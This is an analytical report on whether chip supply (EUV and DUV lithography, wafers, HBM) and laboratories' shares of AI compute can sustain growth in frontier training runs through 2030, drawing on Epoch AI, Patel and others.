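If each of the 20 EUV layers on an N3 wafer took three DUV exposures, the wafer would need about 110 lithography passes instead of 70. The passes are fast, but each has to line up with the others and requires further steps to coat, etch and clean the wafer. ASML's customers reported that going from three masks to one cut the steps for a layer from 100 to 10, so going back to three would require many more non-lithography machines and the clean rooms to hold them.

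ASML also expects demand for immersion DUV machines to exceed supply. It will make about 130 in 2026 and plans the same 30% increases as for EUV. Using multiple DUV exposures on a few layers could save EUV capacity, but TSMC is unlikely to find enough DUV capacity to replace EUV across a whole node.

### More computing per gigawatt

Patel's ceiling is measured in gigawatts of Rubin chips, so it does not directly limit computation. If accelerators in 2030 did twice as much work per watt as Rubin and still needed 2 million exposures per gigawatt, 200 gigawatts of them would provide as much computing as 400 gigawatts of Rubin chips.

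The number of exposures per gigawatt will also change. Chips that draw more power from the same area of silicon need fewer wafers per gigawatt, while chips with more memory need more. Comparing future chips by computation per exposure would avoid this problem, but it requires details of products that Nvidia and its competitors have not yet released.

### China's attempts to build its own machines

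Export controls cover EUV machines and the most advanced DUV machines, but Chinese chipmakers can still buy older DUV models, such as the NXT:1980Di immersion machine shown in heise online's *Lithography systems* (2025). Patel says all of China's 7 nm and 14 nm production relies on ASML's DUV machines. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue, or close to €9 billion, to come from China.

Chinese companies are trying to develop both kinds of machine. Patel is confident that China will be able to make DUV machines entirely from its own parts by 2030, though its developers still buy some components from Japan. He thinks China could build around 100 DUV machines a year by then, but calls this estimate "a shot in the dark". ASML makes several hundred a year, including simpler models.

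He also expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030, but not to produce many. ASML took five to seven years to go from a working machine to mass production. If Chinese developers took as long, a machine that first worked in 2030 would reach mass production between 2035 and 2037. They might be faster because they know the method works and the government will pay for it, but they have to replace thousands of foreign suppliers.

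Chinese EUV machines are therefore unlikely to raise the world's ceiling before 2030. Chinese DUV machines could matter sooner within China because they would let SMIC expand its 7 nm production even if the United States and its allies stopped all sales of foreign machines to China.

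## How large a training run can the chip supply support?

A two-gigawatt cluster, which costs about $100 billion, could perform 2 to 3 × 10²⁸ operations in a four-month training run. That is 40 to 60 times as many as in the largest run with a published estimate. At the end of 2025, the world already had enough working AI chips for three to six such clusters. But those chips are spread across many companies, and each uses most of its share for experiments and serving customers.

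### From chips to training computation

Researchers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it performs:

training computation = accelerators × operations per second × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of its maximum speed that an accelerator reaches in practice. It is well below 100% because chips often wait for data from memory or from each other. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B provides an example. Epoch AI reports that its training took 4 × 10²⁵ operations over 72 days on 16,000 H100s, each capable of about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second:

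utilisation ≈ 4 × 10²⁵ / (16,000 × 10¹⁵ × 72 × 86,400) ≈ 40%

With 8-bit numbers, which developers increasingly use for training, an H100 is about twice as fast. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines an H100-equivalent by this speed, 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. It counts a Blackwell GB200 as 2.53 H100s and puts its power use at 2,090 watts, including its share of the servers. For two gigawatts of Blackwells and a four-month run (1.05 × 10⁷ seconds):

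H100-equivalents ≈ (2 × 10⁹ / 2,090) × 2.53 ≈ 2.4 million

training computation ≈ 2.4 million × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 1.05 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²⁸

A Rubin cluster could do somewhat more. Patel's figure of 5,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second means each Rubin can do the work of about five H100s. The ratio may be higher for 8-bit numbers, since Nvidia designed Rubin mainly for short formats. The table uses the earlier estimates of 256,000 to 350,000 Rubins per gigawatt. Its last row shows the cluster needed for a run that itself costs $100 billion.

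| Cluster | Capital cost | H100-equivalents | Operations in four months | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 gigawatts | $100 billion | 2.6–3.5 million | 2.1–2.9 × 10²⁸ | 40–60 times |
| 20 gigawatts | $1 trillion | 26–35 million | 2.1–2.9 × 10²⁹ | 400–600 times |
| 30 gigawatts | $1.5 trillion | 38–53 million | 3.2–4.4 × 10²⁹ | 600–900 times |

xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, was the largest known run in Epoch AI's summary of July 2026. Developers rarely publish these numbers, so larger runs may exist. Some of the estimates are also weak. Epoch AI labels its figure of 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Claude Opus 4 "speculative".

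Anthropic's Mythos may have used more training compute than Grok 4. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Patel says that its pre-training used less than 200 megawatts for about two months. (Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large collection of data.) Depending on the type of chip, 200 megawatts would power 150,000 to 240,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 0.6 to 1.0 × 10²⁷ operations in that time. Reinforcement learning would add to that total. The two-gigawatt run would use ten times the power for twice as long, so it would be at least 20 times as large even without better chips.

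### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Between 12 and 16 million of them were in operation, if data centres take one or two quarters to install new chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

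According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, mostly in its own TPUs. But owners do not necessarily use their chips themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing, and Google devotes about half of its capacity to cloud customers. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements it shows users.

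Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much computing power each leading laboratory could use in December 2025. The last column shows each laboratory's median estimate as a share of the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents in operation.

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Share of the world's working chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11–15% |
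| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4–5% |

The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported, because the company has disclosed its data centres' power use: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how those companies divide their chips between AI research and other work.

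#### The 10 to 40% range

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher range, citing "one study" for the estimate that a single AI company owns 10 to 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips. The source is almost certainly Epoch AI's August 2024 forecast of AI training in 2030, since the range and wording match.

In 2024, Epoch AI offered little evidence for the range. Its one example was Meta, which had reportedly bought a quarter of the H100s shipped to major companies in 2023. That figure covers only one product in one year, and Meta did not use all of its chips to develop AI models. By the newer estimates, OpenAI and DeepMind were close to the bottom of the range at the end of 2025, and the other three laboratories were at the bottom or below it. Google was in the middle only when measured by the chips it owned.

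The range may fit better in a few years. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic are together getting about 30% of the computing capacity added in 2026 and will get 40 to 50% in 2027. If they split the 2027 share equally, each would get 20 to 25% of that year's new capacity.

### How much of a laboratory's computing goes into one run?

Patel divides a laboratory's computing into 50% for research, 10% for developing the models it will release, and 40% for inference, which means running finished models for users. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI are similar, with about half of its 2025 computing going to research and training and half to inference. Applying Patel's 10% to OpenAI gives:

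| Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Sold worldwide by the end of 2025 | about 20 million |
| In operation | 12–16 million |
| Used by OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Used by OpenAI to develop models for release | 0.17 million |

About 1% of the world's working AI chips would therefore be available for OpenAI's main training runs. Mythos's pre-training used a similar share, 1 to 2%, if it occupied the full 200 megawatts. If OpenAI had trained one model on its whole fleet for four months, it could have performed about 1.5 × 10²⁸ operations, almost 30 times as many as in Grok 4's training. Laboratories chose to use most of their chips for other things, so a shortage of chips did not directly set the size of the largest runs in 2025.

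One reason is that researchers first test changes to a model's design, training data and settings at a small scale, because a mistake in a large run wastes months of computing. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, says a developer wants to be sure the algorithm is right before it commits to a large run.

Patel adds that coordinating many clusters on one run is hard, and that generating more text for reinforcement learning does not always improve the model. But he expects training to take a growing share of the laboratories' computing, because executives and boards would rather spend on better models than pay dividends. Dwarkesh Patel objects that investors might resist. If each gigawatt could earn $100 billion a year, a laboratory with 20 gigawatts that moved another 10%, or 2 gigawatts, from customers to training would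 give up $200 billion of annual revenue.

#### Different chips in different places

A laboratory's chips also come from several generations. Developers usually train on one type of chip, because slower chips would delay the faster ones. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI had 1.48 Hoppers for every Blackwell at the end of 2025. Each Blackwell does 2.53 times as much work as a Hopper, so Blackwells made up 63% of the fleet's computing capacity, or 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic's fleet was even more mixed, with Amazon's Trainium2 chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia GPUs.

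A company could spread a training run across several distant data centres if it paid for the connections between them. Training processes data in batches, and the data centres only need to exchange results after each batch. In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI considered data centres on an 11,000 km loop of optical fibre across the United States. Each exchange would take at least 0.11 seconds, which allows about 240 million batches in 300 days. With batches as large as those reportedly used for GPT-4, a run could reach about 6 × 10³¹ operations before this delay became the limit. The amount of data the links can carry is a tighter limit, but Epoch AI expected links in 2030 to support runs of at least 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

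### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast was that developers would be able to train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030. That is 10,000 times as many as for GPT-4. It considered four possible limits:

| Limit | Largest run in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at many US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰, median 9 × 10²⁹ |
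| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delays within a run | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI expected power to limit training runs first and chip supply second. Its median estimate of the chip limit would allow a run more than four times as large as its overall forecast.

To estimate the chip limit, Epoch AI assumed that the output of AI processors would grow by 30 to 100% a year, in line with expected growth in packaging and HBM. TSMC planned to expand its packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026. For HBM, SK Hynix expected demand to grow by 60% a year, and an analyst firm expected production to grow by 45%. TSMC's forecast for AI chips implied that volume would grow by about 35% a year, and AMD's implied about 60%.

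Epoch AI assumed that production of advanced wafers would grow much more slowly, by 5 to 20% a year. Starting from 100,000 to 330,000 wafers a month, fabs would make 10 to 37 million wafers by 2030, and about 20% would become data-centre GPUs. It also assumed that the leading company would have 10 to 40% of the world's AI chips, use 80% of them for training and run them for two to nine months.

The estimate is about 100 million H100-equivalents for one company's training, with a range of 20 to 400 million. At 40% utilisation, 100 million would perform 9 × 10²⁹ operations in a little over four months, well within Epoch AI's range of run lengths. If TSMC used all its 5 nm and newer capacity for GPUs, the limit would rise to between 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³¹ operations, but this would require enough packaging and memory for all those GPUs.

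Epoch AI also used the figure of 100 million for something else, which is easy to confuse with this result. It calculated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need nearly 20 million H100-equivalents. If one company could get 20% of production, the whole world would need about 100 million. The median forecast is for 100 million in a single company's training fleet, which implies a far larger world total:

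world total ≈ 100 million / (0.20 × 0.80) ≈ 625 million H100-equivalents

### How the forecast has held up

Most of the inputs have grown at least as fast as Epoch AI assumed. The table compares Epoch AI's assumptions with the estimates from earlier sections, many of which also come from Epoch AI.

| Input | Forecast in August 2024 | Estimates since |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS capacity at the end of 2024 | 33,000–35,000 wafers a month | 35,000–40,000 |
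| Growth in CoWoS capacity | 30–100% a year | about 87% in 2025 and 43–86% in 2026 |
| Growth in HBM | 45–60% a year | 94% in 2025, measured in dollars |
| Growth in advanced wafers | 5–20% a year | about 53% in 2025 |
| AI's share of advanced wafers | about 20% on average | 7% in 2024, 10% in 2025, about 30% in 2026 |

Higher prices may account for some of the growth in HBM and wafers, but supply has not fallen behind the forecast.

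Chip sales have also grown quickly. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware rose from $38.9 billion in the year ending January 2024 to $102.3 billion the following year, and was $111.0 billion in the nine months after that. Newer chips also do more work per dollar, so the world's stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and the later count of 20 million probably also includes the last quarter of 2025.

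The stock would have to grow 31-fold, or double every year, to get from 20 million at the end of 2025 to 625 million at the end of 2030. It grew faster than that in 2025, but may not continue to. Patel expects yearly additions to rise from 30 gigawatts in 2026 to between 90 and 100 in 2029, but gave the forecast for 2028 as an upper bound. If the world adds another 100 gigawatts in 2030, and no later chip does more work per watt than Rubin, the total would reach 460 to 610 million. It would be higher with better chips and lower with delays.

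The median forecast for chips therefore still looks reasonable in late 2026, though it depends on several more years of very fast construction. The low end, 20 million chips for one company, looks too cautious because it implies about 125 million worldwide, and by Patel's figures, the world would reach that total around the end of 2027.

#### Is power still the tighter limit?

The power forecast has aged less well. Epoch AI expected the capacity of all US data centres to grow from 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030. Other uses would need 60, leaving 30 for AI. The largest company would have a third of this and use 80% of its share for one run:

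power for one run ≈ 30 × 0.33 × 0.80 ≈ 8 gigawatts

Patel now estimates that about 70% of new AI capacity is in the United States, or 21 gigawatts in 2026 alone. The world already had about 21 gigawatts of AI chips at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's average of 945,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt. If half of those chips were in the United States, the country would pass 30 gigawatts around the end of 2026, four years early.

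Epoch AI deliberately left out any unusual effort to build power plants, such as those OpenAI and its partners have since chosen to build for their own sites. By January 2026, cloud companies were telling TSMC that chips limited them more than power did.

Bengio and colleagues also think that power will probably not stop training runs from growing before 2030. They expect the largest runs that year to need 4 to 16 gigawatts, and US construction to support runs of about 10 gigawatts. A four-month run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations on Rubins would need 14 to 19 gigawatts. Epoch AI calculated only 6 gigawatts for a run of that size because it assumed more efficient chips and a run of about seven months.

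### How can chips be scarce while the largest runs keep growing?

Bengio and colleagues similarly conclude that constraints on chip production are significant but unlikely to prevent the largest models from growing at current rates until 2030, as long as investment continues. They say chip production could support training with 100,000 times GPT-4's computation by then, while current growth would require only 10,000 times. They cite the same study for these figures as for the 10 to 40% range, so they do not independently confirm Epoch AI's forecast. Their figure of 100,000 is about twice Epoch AI's median, though within its range.

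By contrast, Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote in March 2026 that the industry was "firmly in the silicon shortage phase" and that TSMC could not fully meet demand for the next two years. The firm had asked every small AI cloud it knew for a cluster and found none available. Prices were rising even for Hopper GPUs, which were almost two generations old. Epoch AI also found that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% in 2026.

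Both views can be right because they concern different quantities. SemiAnalysis compares the total supply of chips with what all customers want, while Bengio and colleagues ask whether one company can get enough for one run. The chips in that run depend on three factors:

chips in the largest run = world supply × company's share × run's share of the company's chips

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 12% of the world's supply of 14 million chips and used about 10% of its share, or 0.17 million chips, for one run. If the world's supply stopped growing, but OpenAI raised its share to 40% and used 80% of its chips for one run, that run could use 4.5 million chips. That is 27 times as many, enough for runs to keep growing fourfold each year for almost two and a half years. As with the fabs in Shulman's argument, a company can redirect these chips only once.

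In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone has more computing capacity than the pre-training of Mythos could have used. Anthropic gained this capacity without any fab making more wafers, but xAI had fewer chips left for its own models.

Anthropic can outbid others because it earns more from each chip. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Patel puts its revenue at up to $50 million a year per megawatt, more than three times the usual cost of computing. If prices rise by 30%, a start-up or university with a fixed budget gets 23% less computing (1/1.3 ≈ 0.77).

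OpenAI and Anthropic's advantage could shrink. Patel thinks they could get 70 to 80% of new capacity in 2028 only by paying $25 million to $50 million per megawatt. They would struggle to pay that if regulation or safety concerns kept them from releasing their best models, because their revenue would grow more slowly while competitors caught up.

### How long can a larger share make up for scarce chips?

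If the chips in the largest run grow fourfold each year and the world's supply grows by a factor of *g*, a run that starts with a share *s* will use half of all chips after:

years = ln(0.5 / s) / ln(4 / g)

| Starting share | Supply triples each year | Supply doubles each year | Supply grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (about the share used for Mythos) | 12 years | 5 years | 3.6 years |
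| 12% (all of OpenAI's computing) | 5 years | 2.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 20% (OpenAI and Anthropic together) | 3.2 years | 1.3 years | 0.9 years |

The last two rows show what happens if the laboratories' whole fleets grow fourfold each year. OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. At those rates, OpenAI and Anthropic would have half of the world's AI computing in early 2029. If the world's stock only doubled each year, they would reach half in 2027.

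In practice, supply will probably grow by a smaller percentage each year, because the stock gets larger while fabs can add only a limited number of chips. The next table uses Patel's gigawatt figures, with 100 gigawatts in 2030, and assumes the chips are Blackwells in 2026 and Rubins afterwards. It also assumes that the largest training run initially uses 0.2 million H100-equivalents, close to the estimate for Mythos, and that the length of the largest run stays the same.

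| End of year | World stock (millions of H100-equivalents) | Largest run, growing fourfold a year (millions) | Run's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 0.2 | 1% |
| 2026 | 56 | 0.8 | 1.4% |
| 2027 | 120–140 | 3.2 | 2–3% |
| 2028 | 210–270 | 13 | 5–6% |
| 2029 | 330–430 | 51 | 12–16% |
| 2030 | 460–610 | 205 | 34–45% |

The run would need half of the world's chips in early 2031, but its owner would not have enough chips a few months before that. If a company had 40% of the world's chips and used 80% of them for training, it could give the run at most 32% of the total. The run would need more than that by the end of 2030.

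Fourfold annual growth may be an underestimate. Epoch AI more recently estimated that training computation for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. At that rate, the run would need 125 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2029, or 29 to 38% of the world's stock. A year later, it would need 625 million, more than the whole stock in the table. The chip supply would therefore stop the trend around the beginning of 2030 rather than at the end of that year.

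Training for six months instead of two would require a third as many chips for the same computation, so the fourfold run would use only 11 to 15% of the world's stock at the end of 2030. But Epoch AI finds that longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, and this contribution may end after 2027. A very long run also ties the developer to chips and methods that become outdated before the model is finished.

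Once the leading laboratories have most of the world's chips, they can grow only about as fast as total supply. Epoch AI calculates that spending on AI data centres would have to more than double each year to keep computing growing fourfold a year. Spending could already be about $1 trillion in 2027, so sustaining that growth would require AI to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, training runs could still grow, but more slowly.
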